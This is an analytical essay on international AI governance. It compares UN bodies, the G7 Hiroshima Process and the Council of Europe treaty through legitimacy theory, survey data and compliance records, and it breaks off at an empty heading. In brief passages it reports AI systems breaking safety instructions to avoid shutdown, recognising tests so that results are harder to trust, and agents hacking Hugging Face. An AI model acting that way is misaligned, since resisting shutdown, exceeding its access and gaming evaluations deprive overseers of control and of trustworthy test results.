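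A count of ratifications also gives every country equal weight, which would be misleading for AI. A treaty without 30 per cent of its possible members could still cover nearly all advanced AI development if the absent countries had no large data centres. If they included the United States and China, it would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

Help with computing power, data and skills might bring many of the 118 countries into an AI agreement. In exchange, they could promise to report incidents or admit inspectors to future data centres. The offer would do little to attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of all three. Aneja and Gupta also dispute the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries, because that assumption can obscure who profits. A country given only cheap access to foreign companies'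 models could gain membership and technology but no more influence over those companies.

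## Who accepts the UN or a smaller forum as an authority on AI

A country with little influence at the UN may accept a rule made there more readily than one made by the G7. Advocates of the UN rely on this when they argue that universal membership makes decisions legitimate and that states follow legitimate decisions. Both claims depend on what gives an international body authority and who accepts that authority.

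### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and rewarding compliance or penalizing noncompliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Surveys can measure how widely people hold this belief, but not whether it is correct.

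A legitimate institution, meaning one with the right to rule, gives its members a reason to follow even the rules they dislike. Suppose a UN body set a limit on AI training that one government thought too strict. If that government accepted the body's authority, it would have some reason to comply anyway. The body's legitimacy would make no difference to a government that complied only because the limit suited it.

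Buchanan and Keohane also explain why governments need a shared standard of legitimacy. Governments may agree that a problem needs an institution but prefer different ones, because each design favours different interests and values. If every government supported only its favourite, no institution would have enough support to work. A shared moral standard helps them agree on one that is good enough, so the standard has to be less demanding than full justice.

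A body can earn legitimacy through fair procedures or through good results. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, trace this distinction to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who applied it to the European Union. Supporters of universal membership mainly appeal to procedure, while supporters of small forums mostly point to results. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that even undemocratic international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve. On that view, a small forum that made AI much safer could have some authority over countries it had never consulted.

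### The UN and the G7 against a moral standard

The simplest standard for the legitimacy of a global institution is that states have consented to it. The UN meets this standard because every member has accepted its Charter, while the G7 has no founding treaty. Buchanan and Keohane reject the standard. They argue that a government that abuses its own people and was never entitled to rule them has no legitimacy to pass on by consenting. This is also the main objection to calling the UN representative, because a dictatorship's delegate has a full vote in the General Assembly but may not speak for the country's people.

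One reply is that requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that it would also give tyrannies a veto over whether an institution is legitimate. They add that weak states, the majority in multilateral bodies, generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies than inside them. This is a different reason to support the UN, because a small country may be better off arguing with the United States in the Assembly than living with decisions Washington makes alone, whether or not the Assembly represents humanity well.

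If only the consent of democracies counted, the G7 would do better, since all seven members are democracies. Buchanan and Keohane find this standard more plausible but still insufficient. A weak democracy may join a body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) because staying out would be too damaging, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens and often neglect foreigners affected by their decisions. Brazilian and South African voters, for example, cannot remove any G7 government, and Chinese citizens have no elected representative in either the UN or the G7.

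Buchanan and Keohane also consider requiring global democracy, with an equal say for everyone, but reject this for the foreseeable future because there is no worldwide political community to support it. Their own standard normally requires the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. An institution must also not persist in violating basic human rights, and it must do better than the available alternatives, live up to its own procedures and goals, and be able to revise those goals in response to outside criticism.

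The UN meets Buchanan and Keohane's consent condition fairly well. Only two states voted against appointing the Panel, and although one was the United States, the condition does not require every democracy to agree. The G7 has the consent of its own members, but would need that of many other democracies before it could claim authority over them. Neither forum claims much authority at present. Buchanan and Keohane have in mind institutions that attach significant consequences to their rules, which neither the Dialogue nor the Hiroshima Process does. The comparison would matter much more if either forum gained the power to inspect data centres or punish violations.

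The objection about autocracies therefore weakens the claim that the UN represents the world's people, but it does little to support the G7's authority, because the G7 also excludes most democracies.

### What people value in an international body

In late 2016, Dellmuth and colleagues tested how procedure and results affect confidence in international organisations, in an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read a one-sentence statement about an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a statement. Everyone did this three times, for the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

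| Quality that the statement described | Type | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Result | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Result | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Result | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

Every statement raised confidence. Those about procedure raised it by 0.38 points on average and those about results by 0.43, so people seem to care about both. But the statement about an equal say, which universal membership offers, had the smallest effect. The one about efficiency, which supporters of small forums claim as their strength, had nearly twice the effect. This ranking is tentative because the researchers compared each group only with the control group.

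The effects also differed between organisations. Every statement except the one about an equal say raised confidence in the IMF. Only the statements about openness and domestic democracy raised confidence in the UN's work on conflict, and none raised confidence in its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that people expect more of a body with more power over its members. If so, the public may care little about how the UN handles AI while the UN only publishes reports and holds meetings, but much more if it starts sending inspectors.

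Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that people see environmental governance as more legitimate when it involves civil society groups, which is encouraging for the Dialogue. Tana Johnson found that people see organisations as less legitimate when major states such as the United States and Russia have a special say in them. This counts against making AI rules in the Security Council.

People who support the UN may still want it designed differently. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed on nine features, such as who has a veto and which decisions are binding. They surveyed 7,610 people in 2019, according to their summary in Good Authority, *Global citizens want a stronger and more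 democratic United Nations*.

LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* reports that participants wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority over member states. In all six countries surveyed, the least popular proposal was to make decisions binding only on the members that accept them. Existing AI initiatives are even weaker, since they bind nobody. The survey also found that, on many features, the most popular option was one the UN does not currently offer.

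One such option was a second chamber, preferably directly elected by citizens, alongside the government delegates. This would partly answer the objection about autocracies if the elections were free. But participants did not consistently support equality between states. Chinese, Russian and American participants tended to support their own countries' privileges in the Security Council, while people from the other three countries disliked those privileges. Both groups were willing to give a veto to other major countries.

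The public can also judge international organisations less harshly than philosophers do. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024) draws on surveys of about 42,000 people in 17 countries. Most of them did not consider global governance highly undemocratic, and they rated it as more democratic than developing democracies such as South Africa. Some participants first learned about the Security Council veto and the World Bank's voting system, which gives more votes to economically powerful countries, but this did not change their views. If unequal voting rules do not lower people's opinion of an organisation, publicising the General Assembly's equal votes may not gain the UN much support.

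In a survey reported in EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*, support for a democratic world government averaged 75 per cent in countries that were partly free or not free, and was lower in free ones. The researchers suggest that people in free countries may worry about losing democratic privileges.

### Which rules on AI people prefer

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a choice experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants each compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal was aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate the effect of each separately.

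International proposals had a small advantage of 2.9 percentage points. Participants chose them about 51.5 per cent of the time and national ones about 48.5 per cent. Aiming at safety instead of innovation made a much larger difference, of 12.5 points.

| Country | Advantage of international over national rules, in points | Advantage of safety over innovation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.0 | 14.2 |
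| India | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Brazil | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 21.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 22.2 |
| United States | 0.4 | 16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | 1.3 |

Chinese participants preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans showed no preference distinguishable from chance. (The Indian and Chinese results on safety were also too small to distinguish from chance.) China and the United States, whose cooperation matters most for a limit on advanced AI, were the only countries in the study where people did not favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where public preferences reflect a country's competitive position.

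For Americans, the aim of a rule mattered far more than whether it was national or international. Together, the two effects would make Americans about 17 points more likely to choose an international rule for safety than a national rule for innovation, and Chinese participants nearly 3 points less likely. An American politician could probably defend an international agreement to voters by stressing safety, but the same argument would be less persuasive in China.

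The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Of the three areas, only warfare is outside the mandates of the UN's two AI bodies. Even for warfare, Chinese participants strongly preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

The word "international" covers much more than the UN. The questionnaire described international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries", which could mean a UN treaty or OECD principles. Lundgren and Tallberg count both the OECD's AI Principles and the Hiroshima Process as international. They consider the OECD's principles close to the most popular combination, which was safety, government authority and international rules. The Hiroshima Process fits less well because it relies on companies to regulate themselves. Participants with more confidence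 in the UN had only a slightly stronger preference for international rules.

Growing fear of AI would not necessarily help the UN either. People who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety than other participants did, but the two groups differed less in their views on international rules. The experiment took place before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed since.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent of respondents answered with at least 6 out of 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

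Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion. That is plausible because the list had no "don't know" option, but some people may have distrusted everyone on it. Among those who chose one of the arrangements, more than half preferred either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. A multinational partnership need not involve the UN, since a laboratory shared by the G7 countries would qualify. The question was about who should run AI systems, and someone might trust a body to write rules for a laboratory without wanting it to run one.

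People who attached more importance to monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. With each extra point on the ten-point scale, the odds of choosing it instead of "none of the above" rose by about 23 per cent. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI tended to prefer the US government or private firms. Sargent and colleagues conclude that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States. Advocates of the UN instead expect a common institution to ease the tensions.

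### Whom people trust with AI

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed people in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, about the actors involved in governing AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival power least, with other actors, such as international organisations, in between. Both publics could therefore tolerate a common body as a second choice, but neither has an obvious reason to want its own government to give up power to one.

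Other research also finds that people look first to their own governments. Most people in a Pew Research Center survey trusted their own government to regulate AI, while many were sceptical of the United States and China, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. In *Click, Trust, Rule*, Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) surveyed 13,515 internet users in 16 economies for Carleton University, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the polling company Ipsos, and found that 82 per cent wanted their government to do more to regulate AI. The figure was at least 80 per cent in every region, even though trust in AI ranged from 31 per cent in North America to 76 per cent in the two African countries.

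General trust in the UN is moderate. Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters* reports that 58 per cent of more than 35,000 adults in a Rockefeller Foundation poll said they trusted the UN. The IMF scored 44 per cent and the World Health Organization 60 per cent. The Star's *Poll shows huge support for global cooperation, but failing grades for UN* (2025) adds that 75 per cent supported global cooperation if it was proven to solve problems effectively. The poll did not measure trust in the UN on AI.

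In another survey, large majorities viewed both the UN and the smaller G20 favourably, according to the International Environment Forum's *Wide support for effective global governance*. But the G20 includes China, India and Brazil, so its popularity is a poor guide to what people outside the G7 think of the G7.

None of these surveys and experiments asked people to choose between the UN and the G7 as an authority on AI. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same AI rule to all participants, telling some that the UN had adopted it and others that the G7 had, and comparing how many in each group thought their country should obey it.

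### Whether states follow decisions they regard as legitimate

Public support for a UN rule can affect a government only indirectly. Citizens who accept the UN's authority might press their government to comply, or vote against it if it does not. Both Dellmuth et al. and Lundgren and Tallberg cite earlier work that links legitimacy to compliance. Their own experiments measured people's attitudes and did not test whether any government changed its behaviour.

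Lundgren and Tallberg's findings give some reason to doubt that public pressure is strong. They judge that the American approach to AI, which emphasises innovation and self-regulation by companies, least matches what people want, including Americans. If the US government can pursue that approach despite its citizens' clear preference for safety, it could probably also defy a UN body that they mildly approved of. Lundgren and Tallberg expect policies that ignore public opinion to meet more resistance over time, but this is a prediction. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and they prefer national rules anyway.

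Legitimacy could also influence officials directly, if they feel bound by a rule because their country had a fair chance to shape it. This is hard to detect, because governments also follow rules out of self-interest or fear. Buchanan and Keohane note that states accept intrusive WTO rules because they need membership to take part effectively in world trade. So their compliance does not show that they regard the WTO as legitimate. Better evidence would come from rules that are burdensome to follow and that nobody enforces. If states followed such rules more often when a widely accepted body issued them, legitimacy would be a likely explanation.

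In March 2022, the General Assembly passed a resolution with wide support demanding that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, but Russia did not. The example is discouraging, though extreme, since Russia was already at war and the resolution was not binding. Governments that regard leadership in AI as vital to their security may still be almost as hard to influence.

A state that prefers to race alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, would comply with a legitimate body only if defying it meant losing enough votes at home or cooperation from other countries to outweigh the gain. That is more likely when the state has little to gain by cheating. A government might report an AI accident to avoid criticism, but it would be much less likely to give up a decisive military advantage for that reason.

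Legitimacy may have more influence on countries that are not in the AI race but host data centres that inspectors would need to enter. Brazil or South Africa might more readily admit inspectors from a body in which it had a vote than inspectors from the G7, and its government could more easily defend that decision at home. People in both countries favoured international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. But a government that earned a lot from hosting foreign data centres would have to weigh that income against its respect for the UN.

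## What the UN and the G7 have produced on AI

The sixth premise in the case for the UN is that small forums cannot provide what the UN can. The UN and the G7 now both have records on AI to compare. The G7 began its main work on advanced AI in May 2023, and Guterres convened the UN's expert group five months later.

### Three levels of effectiveness

A forum can succeed at three levels. It can make decisions, get governments and companies to change their behaviour, and reduce the problem it set out to address. If a forum wants developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, it succeeds at the first level when it adopts a text asking for the tests, at the second when developers run tests they would otherwise have skipped, and at the third when fewer dangerous models reach the public. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, because developers can ignore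 the text or run tests that miss the danger.

Changed behaviour is harder to measure than decisions because it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from climate policy. After the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their emissions every year, those emissions fell by about 8 per cent compared with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The European companies' emissions are a rough estimate of what the British companies would have emitted without the rule.

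Simpler comparisons can mislead. Suppose companies that join a voluntary scheme tested 80 per cent of their models before it existed and 90 per cent afterwards, while other companies went from 50 to 60 per cent. Both groups improved by 10 points, so the scheme made no measurable difference. Comparing only the later figures would make it seem to add 30 points.

There are few good comparisons of this kind for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reviewed corporate, national and international instruments for governing AI and concluded that evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin". That applies to the G7's instruments as much as the UN's.

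### The UN's resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted one led by China on helping countries build AI capacity. Both covered civilian AI and passed without a vote. The two rivals could evidently agree on general language at the UN, at least that year.

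Both resolutions are recommendations. Natorski observes that UN texts on AI tend to balance opportunities against risks, and the March resolution does too. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions cite the resolution as a precedent for banning uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. But the Assembly did not assign anyone to check whether governments had stopped any such use.

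The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 has had more practical effect because it led to the Panel and the Dialogue. The president of the Assembly launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). Setting up two bodies is still only a first-level success, but it is more durable than a declaration because the bodies can keep producing work.

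### What the Panel concluded

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that agents sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the results harder to trust.

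The Panel also covers benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer and faster discovery of new materials. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models for themselves.

The members also acknowledged that they could not say whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or what will happen to jobs. They think AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but that the risk of a deliberate pandemic is poorly understood. All 40 members broadly agreed with the report, although none had to endorse every point.

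Specialists will have known most of this already, but the report is more useful to ministries without any. It also gives governments that distrust each other's scientists a shared account to argue from, though doubts about the Panel's independence may limit that use.

Some people outside the UN seem to have taken up the findings. Within a month, the five civil society coalitions had cited the Panel on whether existing law can hold AI companies liable for harm, and on AI's potential to erode a shared sense of reality. This shows influence on debate, but nobody has yet shown that a government changed a policy because of the report, which would be surprising this soon. The delegations that met in Geneva on 6 July had only five days to read it.

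### The first Dialogue against its mandate

More than 3,000 participants attended the meeting, including the 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's earlier *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The two figures may cover different groups of people.

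The co-chairs released an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they observed. First, AI holds promise for development, provided countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity instead of merely gaining access. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit. Third, human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system, and children need particular protection from harm. Fourth, governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and institutions, for which the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

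Few governments are likely to object to the first three areas, and none of the four comes with a numerical limit, a deadline or a sum of money. Governments did not negotiate the text, so the four areas are the observations of two ambassadors. The fourth shows that these co-chairs heard support for the UN's role, but they had an obvious interest in hearing it.

Still, the Assembly excluded negotiation from the Dialogue's mandate, so the lack of an agreement is a poor reason to call the meeting a failure. Its task was to hold open, transparent and inclusive discussions, and it did well on openness but less well on transparency and inclusiveness. The five coalitions welcomed the meeting as an important start but complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation, that speakers dealt with human rights unevenly, and that governments and other participants had few chances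 to talk directly. The last complaint is the most damaging because a dialogue depends on direct exchange. The coalitions also asked the Secretariat to help participants from poorer countries obtain visas and to tell speakers when it had added them to the list.

Participants at a session held just after the Dialogue wanted to know more about how the organisers had shaped the agenda. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the months before the second meeting, in May 2027, will determine whether wide participation can lead to shared political understanding. According to the United Nations, the president of the Assembly appointed new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea on 16 October to take on that work.

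### The Hiroshima code and the companies that report on it

The G7 had a detailed text much sooner. Its digital ministers adopted the Hiroshima framework in December 2023, seven months after the leaders launched the process. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe its two main parts in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The guiding principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct asks developers to take eleven actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and supporting technical standards.

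The G7 code is considerably more specific than anything in the General Assembly's resolutions. A developer can check whether it does each of the eleven things the code lists. But the code sets no minimum standard for them, so a developer that tests its models briefly and one that tests them for months can both say they follow it.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a way for organisations to report on how they apply the code, with 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists 25 reports from the first round. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, and Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) also lists Google. After a revision meant to attract a wider range of organisations, the OECD published another 35 reports between October and late November 2026. At least fifteen of the original participants had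 reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Amazon and SoftBank had not.

Much of the growth came from France. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 chair. Japan, which started the process, had supplied nine of the first 25 reports. This suggests that a host government can recruit companies at home, which is a modest change in behaviour. However, many of the newcomers are small firms or users of AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, and their reports contain little about the most advanced systems.

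No company based in China has reported. The first round's rules would have excluded Chinese companies, because participants had to come from countries that belonged to the OECD or the related Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's principles. So the framework has reached most of the leading American developers but none of their main foreign competitors.

### What the reports reveal

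Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. These differences make it hard to compare companies, although enabling such comparisons was one of the framework's purposes.

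Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Many did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the largest developers, which had the most to report, mainly pointed to documents they had published elsewhere. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how.

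The OECD publishes the reports as submitted, without checking them, and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A company could therefore describe a testing programme that barely exists and face no consequence from the OECD, though a false statement might still cause it trouble with customers or regulators.

Some organisations told researchers, including Bogen and colleagues, that writing a report had helped them clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. This is the best available evidence that the Hiroshima Process has changed behaviour, but it is weak because it comes from organisations that chose to take part and concerns their internal procedures, which may or may not make their AI systems safer.

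The effect is even harder to isolate because the same companies face other pressures. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, found that companies emphasised European Union legislation in the first reports as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that improved its testing to prepare for European law could describe the same improvement in its Hiroshima report.

Voluntary disclosure also leaves large gaps. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including any Hiroshima reports they found. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were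 not publicly traded, so it probably understates how openly the leading developers discuss misalignment. The British emissions rule worked on companies that had to report, and the G7 has no comparable requirement.

At the third level there is no sign of success. OpenAI filed its first Hiroshima report in April 2025, and its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. One incident does not prove that the reporting was useless, since there might have been more incidents without it. But the reports contain so few test results that a reader would have had little chance of predicting this one.

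### How well G7 members keep their promises on AI

The G7 also has a regular outside check on whether members keep their promises, which the UN's AI work lacks. Researchers at the University of Toronto give each member +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They then average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that +1 becomes 100 per cent and 0 becomes 50 per cent.

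The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) applied this method to 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Average compliance was 80 per cent by 1 June 2026. The two promises specifically about AI each scored 88 per cent. The first was to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. Six of the eight members, counting the European Union, complied fully, while Japan and the United States complied partly. The second was to use AI in energy systems and supply chains, and Japan and the United Kingdom complied partly with it.

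These good marks are little help in judging whether the G7 makes AI safer. Compliance can be high because the promises have little depth, in the sense used earlier. Both are about spreading AI, and neither requires a government to restrain anyone. Governments that want economic growth might well have funded AI adoption without the summit, and a promise to "sustain" commits them only to continuing.

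The two promises that the Toronto researchers scored are also a small sample. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology commitments at the 2025 summit, of which just over 67 per cent, or about 47, concerned AI. The G7's digital promises in general scored higher in earlier years, at 97 per cent for 2023 and 94 per cent for 2024, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France*.

### The summits of 2025 and 2026

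Despite those commitments, the 2025 summit did little about the most advanced AI systems. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained that the governance of these systems was mostly absent from the discussions, two years after the G7 had taken the lead with the Hiroshima AI Process. BetaKit's *G7 leaders conclude summit with commitments on AI and quantum* reports that the leaders instead stressed AI's potential to increase prosperity.

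G7 leaders returned to advanced AI in Évian in June 2026, in a single paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" its opportunities and risks, and asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". These are instructions to hold more meetings, and the UN produced much the same in Geneva three weeks later.

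*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that the G7 leaders unanimously backed shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They did so in their *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), where the stated purpose of the evaluations is to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders did not promise to evaluate advanced AI for other dangers.

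America's partners worried most about access. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Euronews (2026) reports that allies realised they too could suddenly lose American technology. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), but left it out of their statement on growth. The other six members shared an outlook with the US, but its decision still affected them and they had no part in it. On this subject at least, the G7 had no more control over its strongest member than the UN has.

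### A binding treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced a legally binding treaty on AI, something neither the UN nor the G7 has attempted. Countries outside Europe may join. According to Data Phoenix, the Council's members drafted the text with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Peru.

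The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. These were the European Union and 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Uruguay. Besides the European Union's 27 members, which take part through the Union, 30 states helped with the drafting. Two thirds of those 30 have signed, so interest is reasonably wide.

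Ratification, the step that makes a country legally bound, has gone much more slowly. Only the European Union has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty binds nobody until it has five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The European Union is not a member of the Council, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from Council members.

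Even then, the treaty may change little in the European Union, which declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its existing AI Act. The effect would be greater in a country without such a law, but each country may choose how to meet its obligations regarding private companies. A binding treaty therefore won't necessarily change companies' behavior more than a voluntary code that they have strong reasons to follow.

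### Comparing the records

| | UN | G7 Hiroshima Process | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 22 months from the Compact to the Panel's first report and the first Dialogue | 7 months from launch to the full framework, 23 months to the first company reports | Open for signature since September 2024, not yet in force |
| **Specificity** | Broad areas of agreement; a scientific report without recommendations | 11 actions for developers and 39 reporting questions, with no pass mark | Legal duties, with a choice of how to apply them to companies |
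| **Reach** | Open to 193 states, with 163 delegations at the first Dialogue | Seven countries and the European Union; 35 reports in 2026, none from China | 20 countries and the European Union have signed; only the Union has ratified |
| **Evidence of changed behaviour** | Campaigners cite the Panel; no measured change by governments or companies | Companies describe better internal procedures; nobody has verified this | None yet |

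The G7 clearly produced a text faster than the UN, but the first company reports on actual AI systems took about as long as the Panel's. Counting from the UN's expert group in October 2023 would add eleven months to the UN's time.

On this record, the sixth premise is too strong. A small forum supplied a usable code and persuaded leading American developers to report on it, which the UN has not done. The weaker claim that small forums cannot supply everything is better supported, since no Chinese developers have reported to the Hiroshima Process. The UN has Chinese and American scientists on the same Panel, but it has not obtained reports from Chinese developers either.

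### Why membership may not explain the difference

The G7 and the UN bodies had different mandates, which helps explain why the G7 was more specific. G7 leaders asked for a code of conduct and a way to monitor it. The General Assembly forbade the Panel to prescribe policy and the Dialogue to negotiate, so neither could have produced a code even if all 193 members had wanted one. Size may still matter indirectly, because the Assembly's large membership may be one reason it set such a cautious mandate.

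The G7 also started earlier, writing its code in 2023, when few governments had fixed positions on advanced AI. The UN's two bodies began their substantive work in 2026, after the United States had turned against a larger UN role. Companies have had two chances to report to the OECD, while the Dialogue has met once.

Changes in American policy affected what both the UN and the G7 could do. The United States led an Assembly resolution on AI in 2024 but voted against appointing the Panel in 2026. It also helped write the G7's Hiroshima code, but two years later the G7 largely left the governance of leading models off its agenda. The group's membership had not changed, so a more likely explanation is the change of administration in Washington in January 2025, though wars and trade disputes also took up the leaders' time.

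Child safety offers a fairer comparison, because both forums took it up within a few weeks of each other. In May 2026, the G7's ministers agreed on principles that included age verification and designing digital services to protect minors from the start, as CP24 (2026) reports. The leaders endorsed the principles in June and asked for a review of progress by the end of the year. In July, the UN's co-chairs found broad agreement that children need protection from AI, but didn't say which measures governments should take. The G7 was more specific, but the two forums had different mandates, and it is too early to know whether either result has made children safer.

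The second Dialogue should be a better test, since the same 193 states will have the somewhat stronger mandate of seeking common understandings. If they agree on something more specific than they did in Geneva, and American policy has not changed by then, the first meeting's vagueness was probably due more to its mandate than to the number of countries taking part.

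## How consensus lets single states block or weaken decisions

The second Dialogue, in May 2027, is supposed to agree on common understandings. If governments take "common" to mean that nobody objects, any one of them could keep a sentence out. The General Assembly can settle a disagreement by voting and the G7 cannot, although many people assume that the UN always lets one state block a decision and that smaller forums don't.

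### Consensus, unanimity and the veto

A body decides by consensus when it acts without a vote because no member formally objects. Unanimity is stricter because every member must actively agree. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a text but wants to avoid a dispute can stay silent and let it pass. Under the WTO's founding agreement, only a member present at the meeting can block consensus.

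Under a consensus rule, any single member can block a decision. In the Security Council, only a permanent member can do this, so China can stop a resolution that has the other fourteen votes but Brazil can't. Consensus also lets members block more discreetly, because a delegation in a closed meeting can have a paragraph deleted without outsiders learning who asked, whereas a permanent member of the Council has to vote no in public.

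Under a consensus rule, one objection is enough to stop a text. The Assembly can adopt a resolution without a vote if nobody objects, but if somebody does, any member can call for a vote. The text then passes with a simple majority or, on important questions such as peace and security, with two thirds of those voting. The Assembly appointed the Panel by vote despite American opposition.

In September 2024, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, which contains the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. Under a strict consensus rule, Russia could have held up the document that led to the Panel and the Dialogue.

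The G7 has no voting procedure. If one leader rejects a joint text, the others can weaken it, record the disagreement or do without it.

### The arithmetic of objections

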